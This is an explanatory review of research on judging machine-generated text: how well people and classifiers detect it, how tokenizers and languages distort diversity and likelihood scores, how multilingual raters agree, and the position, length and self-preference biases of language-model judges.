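| Russian | Academic summaries, one at a time | 1 | 80.0% |
| Vietnamese | Wikipedia | 1 | 50.7% |
| Vietnamese | News | 1 | 80.3% |

Wang and colleagues report that readers distinguished machine text from human text with an average accuracy of 87.6% over 16 datasets, or 85.3% when the results are weighted by number of examples. Individual results range from perfect scores to two that were no better than chance. They suggest that Wikipedia text is hard to identify because models see so much of it in training, and that tweets are hard to identify because they are short.

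The result for Arabic tweets is even worse than it looks, because two thirds of the tweets were machine-written and a rater who labelled every tweet "machine" would have scored 67%. In the Levantine dialect, the rater recognized only 14.7% of GPT-4o's tweets as machine text.

Sixteen of the 21 tests had only one rater each. The 50.7% for Vietnamese Wikipedia measures that rater's accuracy fairly precisely, since it covers 600 examples, but another Vietnamese speaker might do much better. The effects of language and text type are also hard to separate. Kazakh raters saw only Wikipedia articles, so their 79.7% doesn't show that Kazakh machine text is harder to identify than Russian machine text.

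The side-by-side display makes these scores look better than scores for single texts. Suppose that each text gives a rater some impression of how machine-like it is, and that these impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for human texts and one for machine texts. If the curves' centres are d standard deviations apart, then

accuracy on pairs = Φ(d / √2)

accuracy on single texts = Φ(d / 2)

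where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 87.6% on pairs then corresponds to about 79% on single texts. That is still far above the 49.9% in Clark and colleagues' test, although the two studies also used different models, languages and kinds of text.

### What gave the machine texts away

Wang and colleagues list five signals that helped raters tell human texts from machine texts. Human texts had more specific details, such as names, dates and links, and more regional, cultural and religious references. They also varied more in length, structure and mood. Machine texts often had bullet points or Markdown symbols, and sometimes slipped into another language, such as Chinese in a Japanese text.

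Some of these signals have little to do with writing. Wang and colleagues note that the human texts may have lost their formatting when they were collected and converted. A rater can then identify the human text by choosing the one without bullet points, without reading either. Removing the formatting from both texts before the test would show how much it helped raters.

The raters then wrote new prompts that told the models to avoid these habits, for instance by adding specific details and varying the structure. They averaged 72.5% accuracy when judging new machine texts from 13 of the datasets. They said the new prompts had fully or partly closed the gap in about half the cases. Cultural detail remained difficult, and the new Arabic tweets often ended in irrelevant hashtags or were inappropriately cheerful.

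Readers in general might score lower than 72.5%, because these raters had helped write the prompts and knew what to look for. How easily people can identify a model's text depends partly on the prompt. The 87.6% comes from models from around 2024 given fairly simple instructions, so it may not hold for current models.

### Which text do readers prefer?

Wang and colleagues also asked ten raters which text they liked best in six datasets covering Chinese, Russian and Arabic. Raters could choose the human text, the machine text from the original prompt, the machine text from the improved prompt, or none. They chose the human text about half the time.

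With one human text and two machine texts to choose from, a rater picking at random would choose the human text a third of the time. If human text wins half of the choices, it does better than chance, and each kind of machine text wins about a quarter on average.

The same arithmetic weakens Wang and colleagues' conclusion that people tend to prefer machine text when they can't identify the source. In the datasets where raters had trouble identifying it, they chose a machine text at least two thirds of the time, but a rater with no preference would also choose one two thirds of the time. Some preferences were stronger, including those for the improved machine texts among the Russian summaries and the original machine texts among the Arabic summaries.

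When raters could identify the human text, they usually preferred it. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a bias towards human writing. Another explanation is that machine text is easy to identify when it is worse, so raters would prefer the human text even without knowing who wrote it. Comments on the Chinese essays fit the second explanation. Raters found the human essays more coherent and sincere, and complained that the machine essays changed topic abruptly and read like lectures.

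The Russian news articles offer a better comparison, because raters with different detection skills judged the same collection. The rater who always identified the human text preferred human writing, while two less accurate raters preferred machine text. But three people can differ in taste for many reasons. A direct test of bias would show different readers the same text, labeled as human-written for some and machine-written for others.

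Raters didn't always prefer human writing, even when they could easily identify it. They recognized the human answers on Zhihu almost every time. But on 100 emotional questions, about subjects such as divorce and depression, three of four raters preferred the machine answers to the human ones, some of which were mean-spirited.

### Preferred, indistinguishable or as good?

These results come from three different questions: which text readers prefer, whether they can tell if a person or a machine wrote it, and whether one text is as good as the other. The answers can differ even for the same pair of texts.

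Suppose 100 readers compare two articles about a shipwreck, one written by a person and one by a machine. The machine's article is more polished, and 70 readers prefer it. Only 50 identify the source correctly, because half the readers think polish is a sign of a machine and half think it is a sign of a professional writer. A historian then notices that the machine's article has invented the captain's name and the date of the wreck. These errors make it the worse article, even though most readers prefer it and half misidentify its source.

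Readers in this example are only 50% accurate because they can see a difference between the texts but don't know which source it points to. Clark and colleagues' workers had this problem when they drew opposite conclusions from the same feature. To support a claim that texts are indistinguishable, researchers should use raters who know the typical patterns in the model's text and show that their accuracy is close to chance, with a narrow confidence interval.

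A clear win in a blind comparison is enough to show that readers prefer machine text, but the result applies only to readers like those in the test. Showing that machine text is as good as human text is harder, because it requires raters who can recognize the faults that matter, enough text for those faults to appear, and an equivalence test. The crowd workers who judged the Microsoft system weren't professional translators and saw one sentence at a time, so their scores were weak evidence that its translations were as good as a professional's.

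### One convincing text isn't enough

In all of these tests, raters judge texts one at a time or in small groups, so the tests can miss a lack of variety. Suppose people write four headlines for a story, each 25% of the time, while a model always writes the first. A rater who sees one headline can't tell whether the model wrote it, since a person might have written it too. The rater would be wrong half the time, just as with a model that wrote all four equally often.

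The classifier that Hashimoto and colleagues built can detect this because it also uses the model's own probabilities. Their score, HUSE, is twice its error rate, so 1 means that human and machine sentences are indistinguishable and 0 means that they are completely distinguishable. In the headline example, the best classifier labels the first headline "machine" and the others "human". It is wrong only when a person wrote the first headline. If half of the headlines come from people, that happens 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5% of the time, so HUSE is 0.25. The quality score, which uses only the rater's judgement, is 1. The variety score is

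variety = 1 + HUSE − quality = 1 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.25

Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the best classifier needs only two numbers for each sentence: how likely the model is to produce it and how likely a person is to produce it. Nobody knows the second number, so they asked 20 crowd workers to rate how typical each sentence was and averaged the ratings. On Reddit comments, these averages had a correlation of 0.92 with the log of how often the sentences occurred.

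One pair of headlines shows what the model's probabilities add to human scores. After the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, dismissed their president and general manager, a journalist wrote "NFL's Bills shake up front office." The model generated a headline about the team sacking him. Crowd workers scored both headlines 4.3. But at a temperature of 0.7, the model would almost never have generated the journalist's version, because it gave "front office" a low probability.

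Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 also made a conversation model's replies more convincing but less varied. Its quality score rose from 0.56 to 0.92, while its variety score fell from 1.00 to 0.57. Its HUSE score fell from 0.56 to 0.49, so the replies as a whole became easier to distinguish from human ones, even though raters found individual replies more typical.

HUSE requires the model's exact probabilities, and Hashimoto and colleagues tested it only on single sentences. A low score proves that the model's text differs from human text, but a high score doesn't prove that they match, because a classifier with better information might still find a difference. Distribution metrics such as MAUVE don't need the model's probabilities, but they can detect only the differences that their embeddings capture.

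### The words a decoding rule never picks

Truncation rules such as top-k and nucleus sampling also exclude some of the tokens people choose. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias and colleagues found that 8% to 18% of the tokens in human text fall outside the set these rules allow. Even at 8%, a 200-token human passage contains about 16 tokens that the rule could never have picked. People usually pick one of the model's top two tokens, but they occasionally pick one so far down the list that the average rank of their choices is between 50 and 155.

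A reader wouldn't notice that less likely words are missing from any one passage, since the likelier words also fit. But Garcés Arias and colleagues' classifiers could usually identify machine text from only its diversity and coherence scores. Across 1.8 million texts from six open models, their mean AUC was near 0.97. The AUC is the chance that a classifier rates a random machine text as more likely to be machine-written than a random human text. This is almost the same task as picking the human text from a pair, which Wang and colleagues' raters did correctly 87.6% of the time on average, though with different texts.

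A classifier trained only on GPT-2 XL's output also worked on newer open models, with a mean AUC of 0.949, so machine texts from different models must share some statistical patterns. The decoding rule affects how strong these patterns are, with a mean AUC of 0.997 for beam search and 0.948 for top-k sampling.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the missing words. Garcés Arias and colleagues tested two rules that drop tokens below a minimum probability instead of keeping a fixed number or share. At their loosest settings, these rules excluded about 4% to 5% of the tokens humans chose, compared with 8.8% for nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. If missing words make text detectable, text from these rules should be harder to detect. Qwen2-7B's text was harder to detect, with the AUC falling by up to 0.16. But some of the looser settings made GPT-2 XL's text slightly easier to detect, so missing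 words can be only part of the explanation.

Detectability had almost no correlation with quality in the LMU ratings, and nobody rated the texts from the two minimum-probability rules. So the experiment doesn't show whether the Qwen texts that were harder to detect were also better to read.

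## What changes when the texts are in many languages?

*A Frustratingly Simple Decoding Method for Neural Text Generation* (2023) compares decoding methods in four languages and also gives the diversity scores of human text: 93% in German, 88% in French, 75% in Chinese and 56% in Japanese. A score of 75% would therefore be ordinary for Chinese text but would mean unusually repetitive text in German. Some of the difference between languages may come from the texts themselves, because the Japanese ones came from a fake-news collection and the others from Wikipedia. But even with identical content, the score depends on the language and on how a program splits the text into tokens.

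### The same sentence in English and Hindi

"The sea was calm and the sea was calm" has a diversity score of 37% when each word counts as one token. In Hindi, the sentence is "समुद्र शांत था और समुद्र शांत था" (samudra shānt thā aur samudra shānt thā). It has seven words instead of nine because Hindi has no word for "the".

| Version | Tokens | Distinct 2-grams | Distinct 3-grams | Distinct 4-grams | Diversity |
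|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, one token per word | 9 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 6 | 37% |
| Hindi, one token per word | 7 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 53% |
| Hindi, one token per character | 26 | 14 of 25 | 14 of 24 | 14 of 23 | 20% |

The last row counts vowel signs as characters and leaves out spaces. All three versions repeat the same statement once, but the Hindi score is well above the English score when measured in words and well below it when measured in characters.

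A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually builds its vocabulary from common character sequences in a large collection of text. If most of that text is English, English words tend to get their own tokens, while Hindi words are split into several. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) measured nine tokenizers on the languages of India. With the tokenizers of GPT-4 and Qwen2.5, text in Devanagari, the Hindi script, averaged about one character per token, as in the last row of the table.

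Counting n-grams in words instead of tokens avoids this problem, but not every language marks where words begin and end. Thai has spaces between phrases rather than words, so Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, counts tokens per character for Thai and tokens per word for languages with spaces between words. The tokenizer of gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, uses 1.3 tokens per word in English, 1.5 in French and 1.7 in German. GPT-2's tokenizer uses 7.5 tokens per word in Hindi. The tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 uses 0.37 tokens per character in Thai. Gubler warns against comparing such numbers across languages, because the units and scripts differ.

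### How much text fits into 200 tokens?

Tokens per word can mislead even when both languages put spaces between words, since one language may need more words to express the same thing. Sharma (2026), in *Fewer Words, Not Fewer Tokens*, counted the words in 1,012 sentences and their translations. There were 21,901 words in English, 25,643 in Hindi and 16,975 in Sanskrit, which often fuses several words into one.

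The number of tokens per translated sentence is a better guide to how much content a reader gets. The table uses Arimbur and colleagues' measurements on 2,009 sentences and adds how many sentences would fit into 200 tokens, the limit in Su and Collier's English test.

| Language | GPT-4 tokenizer: tokens per sentence | Sentences in 200 tokens | GPT-4o tokenizer: tokens per sentence | Sentences in 200 tokens |
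|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26 | 7.6 | 26 | 7.7 |
| Hindi | 126 | 1.6 | 41 | 4.9 |
| Tamil | 202 | 1.0 | 52 | 3.9 |
| Odia | 330 | 0.6 | 131 | 1.5 |

With GPT-4's tokenizer, a 200-token limit would cut off a Hindi text in its second sentence and an English one in its eighth. The Hindi text might look better just because it is shorter. With Su and Collier's 64-token limit, raters may likewise have had more to read in some of the 16 languages than in others.

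These numbers depend heavily on the tokenizer's design. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) compares two tokenizers that differ only in their rule for which characters belong to a word. The better rule cut Nepali from 4.78 to 1.58 tokens per word and raised English slightly, from 1.276 to 1.303.

Splitting words also distorts likelihood scores. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1%. As a single token, the word has a perplexity of 100 and a coherence score of −4.6. If the tokenizer splits it into four pieces whose probabilities multiply to 1%, the perplexity falls to 3.2 and the coherence score rises to −1.15, although the word's probability is the same. Sharma leaves perplexity out of the study because it isn't comparable across tokenizers.

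*Morphology Matters* (Park, Steimel and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by summing −log p over whole Bible verses, which have the same content in all 92 languages studied. That doesn't work for open-ended generation, where every continuation has different content. Averaging per character would remove the effect of the tokenizer, but a Chinese character carries much more meaning than an English letter.

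### Languages with many word forms

One verse in Park and colleagues' study reads "And he killed James the brother of John with the sword". The English has eleven words, but the Turkish version, "Yuhannanın kardeşi Yakubu kılıçla öldürdü", has five because Turkish uses endings where English uses separate words. For example, "kılıçla" means "with the sword". Human experts split the Turkish verse into eleven meaningful parts, while a common tokenization method, which merges frequent character sequences, split it into six.

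Exact repetition is rarer in languages that use word endings where English uses separate words. In English, "with the sword" and "of the sword" share the 2-gram "the sword". The Turkish equivalents, "kılıçla" and "kılıcın", are two different words, so a story that mentions the sword often can have a higher diversity score in Turkish than in English. A tokenizer that separates the endings weakens this effect because it counts repeated parts of words.

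Languages can differ greatly in how varied their word forms are. Linguists measure this variety with the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the number of all words. According to *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020), the ratio for the New Testament is about nine times as high in St. Lawrence Island Yupik, an Indigenous language of Alaska and Siberia with very long words, as in English. Like the diversity score, the ratio falls as a text gets longer, so researchers commonly calculate it over a fixed-size window, as *What do complexity measures measure?* (2022) notes.

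### Metrics built on English models

MAUVE usually uses embeddings from GPT-2 Large, which was trained on little Hindi. Its tokenizer splits Hindi into 7.5 tokens per word, so a 256-token excerpt holds only about 34 words. The model may therefore give good and bad Hindi texts similar embeddings, in which case MAUVE can't distinguish them. A likelihood scorer that models a language poorly may likewise assign low probability to correct words that were rare in its training data, and so give higher scores to texts with simple vocabulary or English loanwords.

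Translation researchers face this problem too. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) note in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* that metrics such as COMET, which use a trained language model, agree better with people than word-overlap scores do but are unreliable for languages with little training data. The paper instead uses chrF++, which mainly counts shared character sequences and so gives partial credit when a translation uses the right Turkish word with the wrong ending. But chrF++ still compares a text with a reference, so it has the same weakness as BLEU for open-ended generation.

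A multilingual embedding model is an obvious replacement, but its embeddings may not be sensitive to quality in every language it officially supports. Researchers could repeat Liu and colleagues' damage test in each language. If a metric passes in English but fails in Thai, they can't conclude much from a small gap between machine and human text in Thai.

### Model, method, reference text or raters?

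Machine text could come closer to human text in Dutch than in Thai for at least four reasons. The model may be better at Dutch. The decoding method, or its settings, may suit the model's Dutch probabilities better. The Thai human texts may be better written, or the Thai raters may be stricter. A single percentage for each language isn't enough to tell these reasons apart.

The four-language comparison from 2023 shows how varying one thing at a time helps. It ran several decoding methods on three open models of about 7 billion parameters. These are the diversity scores for two of the methods:

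| Language | Human text | BLOOM, nucleus | BLOOM, contrastive | OPT, nucleus | OPT, contrastive | LLaMA, nucleus | LLaMA, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 93% | 93% | 20% | 91% | 83% | 94% | 90% |
| French | 88% | 90% | 50% | 89% | 84% | 90% | 90% |
| Japanese | 56% | 56% | 4% | 73% | 42% | – | – |
| Chinese | 75% | 72% | 7% | – | – | – | – |

Contrastive search with BLOOM produced very repetitive text in all four languages, while nucleus sampling with the same model scored close to human text. With LLaMA, contrastive search did well in both languages tested. The failure therefore comes from combining contrastive search with BLOOM, though someone who had tested only BLOOM in Chinese might have attributed it to the language.

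With OPT, however, the effect of the decoding method seems to depend on the language. The gap between nucleus sampling and contrastive search is 8 points in German, 5 in French and 31 in Japanese. The change from Wikipedia to news could also explain these differences.

One reason for such differences is that the same setting can have different effects in different languages. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) reports that models are much less certain of the first token of an answer in languages with little training data. In an invented example, the two likeliest tokens hold 90% of the probability in English, but it takes the fifty likeliest to reach 90% in Bengali. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 would then draw from two tokens in English and fifty in Bengali. Using the same p for every language could therefore put languages with little training data at a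 disadvantage.

The best setting also depends on what researchers measure. *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* (2026) tested different temperatures for generating text in Tulu, a language of southern India with very little text online. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered grammatical accuracy from 87% to 79% but improved fluency from 3.4 to 4.2 out of 5.

### Few recent comparisons

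Studies since 2025 that compare decoding methods on open-ended text in several languages are rare. Most of the multilingual work concerns translation:

- Hirak and colleagues translated into 124 languages with beam widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7 and found that the best width varied widely by target language. They knew of no earlier study of how the best decoding method depends on a language's grammar.
- *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compares beam search, top-k and nucleus sampling, among others, as ways to generate training data for smaller translation models.
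- *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) reports that raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 hurt every language pair, while lowering it to 0 helped nearly all of them slightly.

These results may not carry over to stories or articles. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the subject, but it varies the language a model reasons in rather than the decoding method. Mixing several reasoning languages at temperature 1.0 made the outputs about as varied as reasoning in English at temperature 2.0.

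### Replies in the wrong language

In multilingual tests, the model may also switch languages, which rarely happens in English. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, built a benchmark for this in 15 languages. A reply passes the line-level check if every line is in the right language. The word-level check, applied only to replies that pass, detects stray words from another language, such as an English word in a Japanese sentence.

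Training can matter far more than decoding. At the same sampling settings, the base version of Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, passed the line-level check an average of 94.7% of the time across six languages. The version trained to follow instructions tended to answer in English, so it passed only 12.1% of the time, and never in Korean. Its successor, Llama 3.1, passed at least 94% of the time in every language when users wrote in that language.

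Sampling settings had a smaller but clear effect on single words. With Cohere's Command R, the average word-level pass rate fell from 97.2% at temperature 0 to 86.5% at temperature 1 (83.5% in the paper's running text). The drop varied a lot by language. The rate fell from 96.9% to 74.5% in Japanese, but only from 97.6% to 95.9% in Arabic. At a temperature of 0.3, changing p between 0.1 and 0.75 made little difference.

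Marchisio and colleagues examined 15 Chinese replies, in which the model switched to English at nine points. Nucleus sampling chose from an average of 3.56 tokens at those points, compared with 1.61 elsewhere. A switch is therefore more likely when the model is uncertain, which is also when a loose sampling setting allows the most tokens.

Greedy search doesn't prevent a model from switching into the wrong language. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, used a translation test to provoke switches in Qwen3-8B. At the points where sampling could have picked a token from another language, such a token was the model's top choice 56.74% of the time. A token from the right language was nearly always among the top three, so they trained a small network to block unwanted scripts. In a larger Qwen model, the network cut the share of replies with misplaced Latin letters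 from 4.4% to 0.4%. For comparison, the share was 0.67% for GPT-5-Chat and 0.35% for Claude Sonnet 4, both leading commercial models of 2025.

An evaluation should count replies in the wrong language as failures and report how many there were. If researchers drop these replies, a method that produces many of them is judged only on its replies in the right language. If researchers keep them without checking, a switch into English can raise the diversity score by adding new n-grams. The count also depends on the length limit. Marchisio and colleagues capped replies at 100 tokens and point out that when a tokenizer splits words into more pieces, there is less text in which a mistake can occur.

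### Raters in 47 language varieties

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest sets of human judgements, with 6,423 pairs of model responses and 81,014 annotations across 47 language varieties. It treats European and South American Spanish separately, for example, and includes varieties such as Hindi written in Latin letters.

Prompts began as English templates with gaps for a country, a nationality or a holiday. Native speakers translated the templates and filled in local details, so that a question about preparing for a holiday named one that people in the region celebrate. Raters came from the region where people speak the language variety and had to pass a screening test. They saw two responses in random order and scored each from 1 to 5. At least three raters judged each pair.

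Each prompt tested one of four dimensions, and written rubrics explained what each score meant:

- *Fluency* covers grammar, clarity and coherence.
- *Tone* covers whether the response is helpful, engaging and fair.
- *Localized tone* covers local expressions and cultural sensitivity.
- *Localized factuality* covers whether the response is correct and complete for the place in question.

Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.84, compared with 0.54 for Pariksha, a 2024 dataset of 200 prompts in 10 languages. The rubrics and the feedback raters got from one or two trained experts per language probably helped. But the two alphas aren't directly comparable, because Pariksha's raters scored different responses on a scale from 0 to 2, and alpha tends to be higher when the texts differ more in quality.

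MENLO compares responses from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick with each other. It has no human-written responses, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a response is as good as a native speaker's. It also has only about 137 pairs per variety, or 34 per dimension, which is too few to reliably detect even a 60:40 preference. A study of decoding methods would need many more pairs in each language.

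Using a translated rubric also means assuming that readers everywhere care about the same qualities. Pham and colleagues instead derived their criteria from German speakers' ratings. They found precision and grammaticality for translations, and logic and clarity for summaries; only complexity was common to both. If the criteria change that much between two tasks in one language, they may also change between languages.

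### When raters of one language don't agree

Even professional annotators can produce unreliable ratings. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, had professionals mark errors in translations for 70 language pairs. Different annotators marked each segment in each of two rounds, and all had to be native-level speakers of the target language. For English–Hindi and English–Thai, agreement between the rounds was near zero or negative. One round may have been faulty, since a model's scores agreed much better with one round than with the other.

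If annotators disagree this much, two systems will tend to look equally good whatever their real quality. A finding that machine text matches human text in Thai is therefore hard to interpret without the agreement figure for Thai. An average over all languages could hide the problem completely. (Su and Collier's raters did prefer human text clearly in both Hindi and Thai, so their verdicts there weren't just noise.)

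High agreement can mislead as well. On a public set of English–Egyptian Arabic translations, Almaghout and colleagues found an alpha above 0.90. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, and both rounds of annotators gave those a zero. The annotators agreed on which variety of Arabic they were reading, but that is little evidence that they would agree on the quality of two good Egyptian texts.

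### A design that isolates the decoding method

No study can make Thai and English scores directly comparable, but it can compare two decoding methods within each language and then ask whether the difference between them varies. One way to set this up is:

1. Use the same multilingual model in every language. It will be better in some than in others, but both decoding methods face the same strengths and weaknesses.
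2. Take prefixes from texts originally written in each language, matched for type, subject and date. Translated prefixes would match more closely in content, but translations tend to be longer than original writing.
3. Tune both methods separately in each language, on prefixes kept out of the final test, with the same number of settings for each method.
4. Set the length of prefixes and continuations in sentences or characters. If characters, use translated texts to work out how many carry about the same content in each language, and include translations in both directions so that their extra length doesn't favour one side.
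5. Recruit raters from the region, give every language the same training, and include damaged and paraphrased human texts as controls. If Thai raters miss contradictions that Finnish raters catch, the two groups' ties don't mean the same thing.
6. Compare both methods with the same human continuations. An unusually weak set of human texts then flatters both methods and should largely cancel out of the difference between them.

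The analysis should let the effect vary by language. A simple version for untied verdicts is

log-odds that a rater prefers A to B = average advantage of A + language effect + prefix effect + rater effect

The language effect is how far A's advantage in one language departs from the average. A program estimates all the language effects together and pulls uncertain ones towards the average. Suppose A leads B by 20 points on average, and the true leads vary between languages with a standard deviation of 10. If Thai raters give A a lead of 45 points with a standard error of 7, a good estimate for Thai is

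20 + (45 − 20) × 10² / (10² + 7²) ≈ 37 points

This protects against reading too much into one extreme result, since in a study of 16 languages one is bound to come out highest.

Counting the languages in which a result is significant can't replace this analysis. Suppose A leads by 15 points in Finnish and by 5 in Thai, each with a standard error of 5. The Finnish lead is significant and the Thai lead isn't. But the leads differ by 10 points, with a standard error of about 7, so chance could easily explain the difference.

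## Can a language model replace human raters?

Comparing decoding methods in many languages takes thousands of human verdicts, and careful ones are expensive. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) paid people about $25 an hour to compare chatbot responses and explain their choices. Each comparison took 12 minutes, so it cost about $5. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a verdict from a judge model cost between 0.1 and 1.5 cents. At 0.1 cents each, the 19,600 untied verdicts needed to detect a 51:49 preference would cost about $20.

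The main obstacle is therefore possible bias rather than random error. The judge's verdicts may differ systematically from people's, and collecting more verdicts doesn't correct that.

### What the judge sees

The judge's prompt contains the prefix, the criteria, a format for the answer, and either one continuation to score or two to compare. Many prompts also include a rubric.

Whitehouse and colleagues tested these choices on about 1,770 pairs of responses from MENLO, their collection of human judgements in 47 language varieties. The judges always scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the higher-scoring response as the judge's preference. The table shows how often this preference matched the human one, counting ties as a possible answer.

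| Judge | One text, no rubric | One text, rubric | Side by side, no rubric | Side by side, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.7% | 41.7% | 57.0% | 59.2% |
| o3 | 45.1% | 45.1% | 58.0% | 58.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.5% | 37.4% | 56.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.5% | 40.5% | 54.1% | 57.1% |

All eight judges did better when they saw both responses. A side-by-side display had also helped Karpinska and colleagues' crowd workers. Ties may explain part of the judges' gain, because separate scores on a five-point scale are often equal even when people prefer one response. Rubrics added an average of 2.5 points when judges scored one text at a time, but only about one point when they compared two side by side. Three graded examples raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on single texts only to 44.0%.

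Training on human scores raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy further, from 56.3% to 62.6%. Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded it for matching the scores and for picking the text people preferred. They describe its agreement with people as comparable to agreement between human annotators, but it still got more than a third of the preferences wrong. The accuracy of a smaller Qwen judge, trained the same way, ranged from 37.9% in Bengali to 82.1% in Turkish. Most of that range is probably noise, because each variety had only about 38 test pairs. Even if the judge were equally accurate in all 47 varieties, chance alone would spread its results from about 42% to 78%.

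The researchers then used the Qwen judge's scores to train a chat model. People and the Llama judge compared the model's responses before and after this training in ten languages:

| | Preferred new version | Tie | Preferred old version | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama judge | 69.7% | 20.7% | 9.6% | +0.86 |
| Human raters | 55.7% | 9.1% | 35.2% | +0.36 |

The judge's scores and the human ratings both showed a gain, but the gain was more than twice as large in the judge's scores. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that judges may favor text that exaggerates native style. The model was also trained to score well with a judge, so it could have learned whatever judges overrate. Researchers who tune a decoding method on judge scores face a milder form of the same risk.

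### Position, length and family resemblance

Researchers check for position bias by showing the judge every pair twice, once in each order. If it picks the text in the same position both times, the two verdicts conflict, and averaging them gives a tie. Mikhailov and colleagues tested 12 judges in seven languages. On average, the judges picked the first text in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second text in 4.2%. They kept the same verdict after the swap only 64.8% of the time, though Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, did so 86.8% of the time.

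Newer judges may be better, but the evidence is mixed. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that position bias has almost disappeared from this year's judges. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), however, GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 55.6% of the pairs in one collection of long texts, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) suggests that such results differ partly because judges are less consistent when the two texts are close in quality. Continuations from the same model under two reasonable decoding settings are often close in quality, so researchers comparing decoding methods should expect a lot of inconsistency.

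Language-model judges also favour longer texts more than people do. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, the judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time and people 60.2%. For overall quality, the gap between judges and people was near zero when the lengths differed by less than a quarter, but 9.1 points when one response was at least twice as long as the other. Cutting texts to similar lengths should therefore remove much of this extra preference for length.

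Researchers can also adjust for length in the analysis. *OSCAR* (2026) adds terms for position, length and the judge's own model family to a Bradley–Terry model. But removing the entire length effect would overcorrect, since people also prefer longer responses. The size of the length bias depends on the test. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured almost none in 21 judges, while *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found it in all five of its 2026 judges.

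Many judges prefer text from their own model family. Mikhailov and colleagues paired judges with related models and found that in nine of 12 pairings, the judge favoured the related model's responses by 5.2 to 11.0 points. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), however, found no significant effect after controlling for quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than other judges ranked them, and hiding the models' names didn't help. This bias should mostly cancel out when two decoding methods use the same model, but it doesn't when a model's text is compared with a human's.

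Adding more judges doesn't solve these problems, because judges make similar mistakes. Mikhailov and colleagues' five best judges agreed more with each other (kappa 0.46) than with people (0.28), and their majority vote did slightly worse than the best single judge. Judges also called far fewer ties than people did. In 57% of the cases where all five judges agreed with each other but not with the human annotator, the annotator had called a tie. Only one annotator labelled each pair, so some of these disagreements may be the annotator's mistakes. The shortage of ties matters for claims that machine text matches human text. Su and Collier's raters called a tie in 52% of the English comparisons with human text, and a judge that avoids ties would turn many of those into wins for one side.

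Asking the judge to explain its verdicts doesn't guard against wrong ones, because the explanations usually support the verdict even when it is wrong. Two people per language read judges' explanations without seeing the texts. When the judge's verdict was wrong, they could work out that verdict from 87% of the explanations, and the correct one from only 2%.

### Preferences that go in circles

A judge's preferences are non-transitive if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Position bias alone can cause this. Suppose three continuations are equally good and the judge always picks the one shown first. If the prompts show A before B, B before C, and C before A, each text wins once and no ranking fits the results. If each pair is shown in both orders, each text in the pair wins once, so all three comparisons are ties.

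A judge can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when different qualities decide different pairs. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested four sets of three chat models and found non-transitive verdicts in every set, including one where the models' win rates on a public leaderboard were far apart (51.3%, 26.5% and 14.7%) and one where they were close (26.5%, 25.6% and 22.1%). *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that written reasoning made pairwise verdicts more accurate but also more often non-transitive.

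Scoring each text separately rules out circles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) because numbers always have an order. However, Whitehouse and colleagues' results show how much this can reduce accuracy. A study that ranks several decoding methods can instead compare every pair directly and report how often circles occur.

### Why did judges do badly in Bashkir and well in Korean?

*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (Arabov and Khaybullina, 2026) tested language models as judges of text in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia with little text online. Three open judge models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored texts written by six models and compared the texts in pairs. Three native speakers scored 100 of the texts and agreed fairly well (alpha between 0.69 and 0.77).

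The native speakers put YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B first, with an average of 3.28 out of 5, and Mistral-7B second, with 2.52. The judges' pairwise comparisons reversed that order, giving Mistral a win rate of 53% and YandexGPT 44%.

This reversal is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems. Neither Mistral nor YandexGPT lost a comparison, so the judges must have called a tie whenever they compared the two. Their order therefore depends on wins against the four weaker models. Mistral won 18 of its 34 comparisons and YandexGPT 16 of its 36, a difference that chance could easily produce. Arabov and Khaybullina, who didn't control for length, suggest that the judges may have favoured longer texts.

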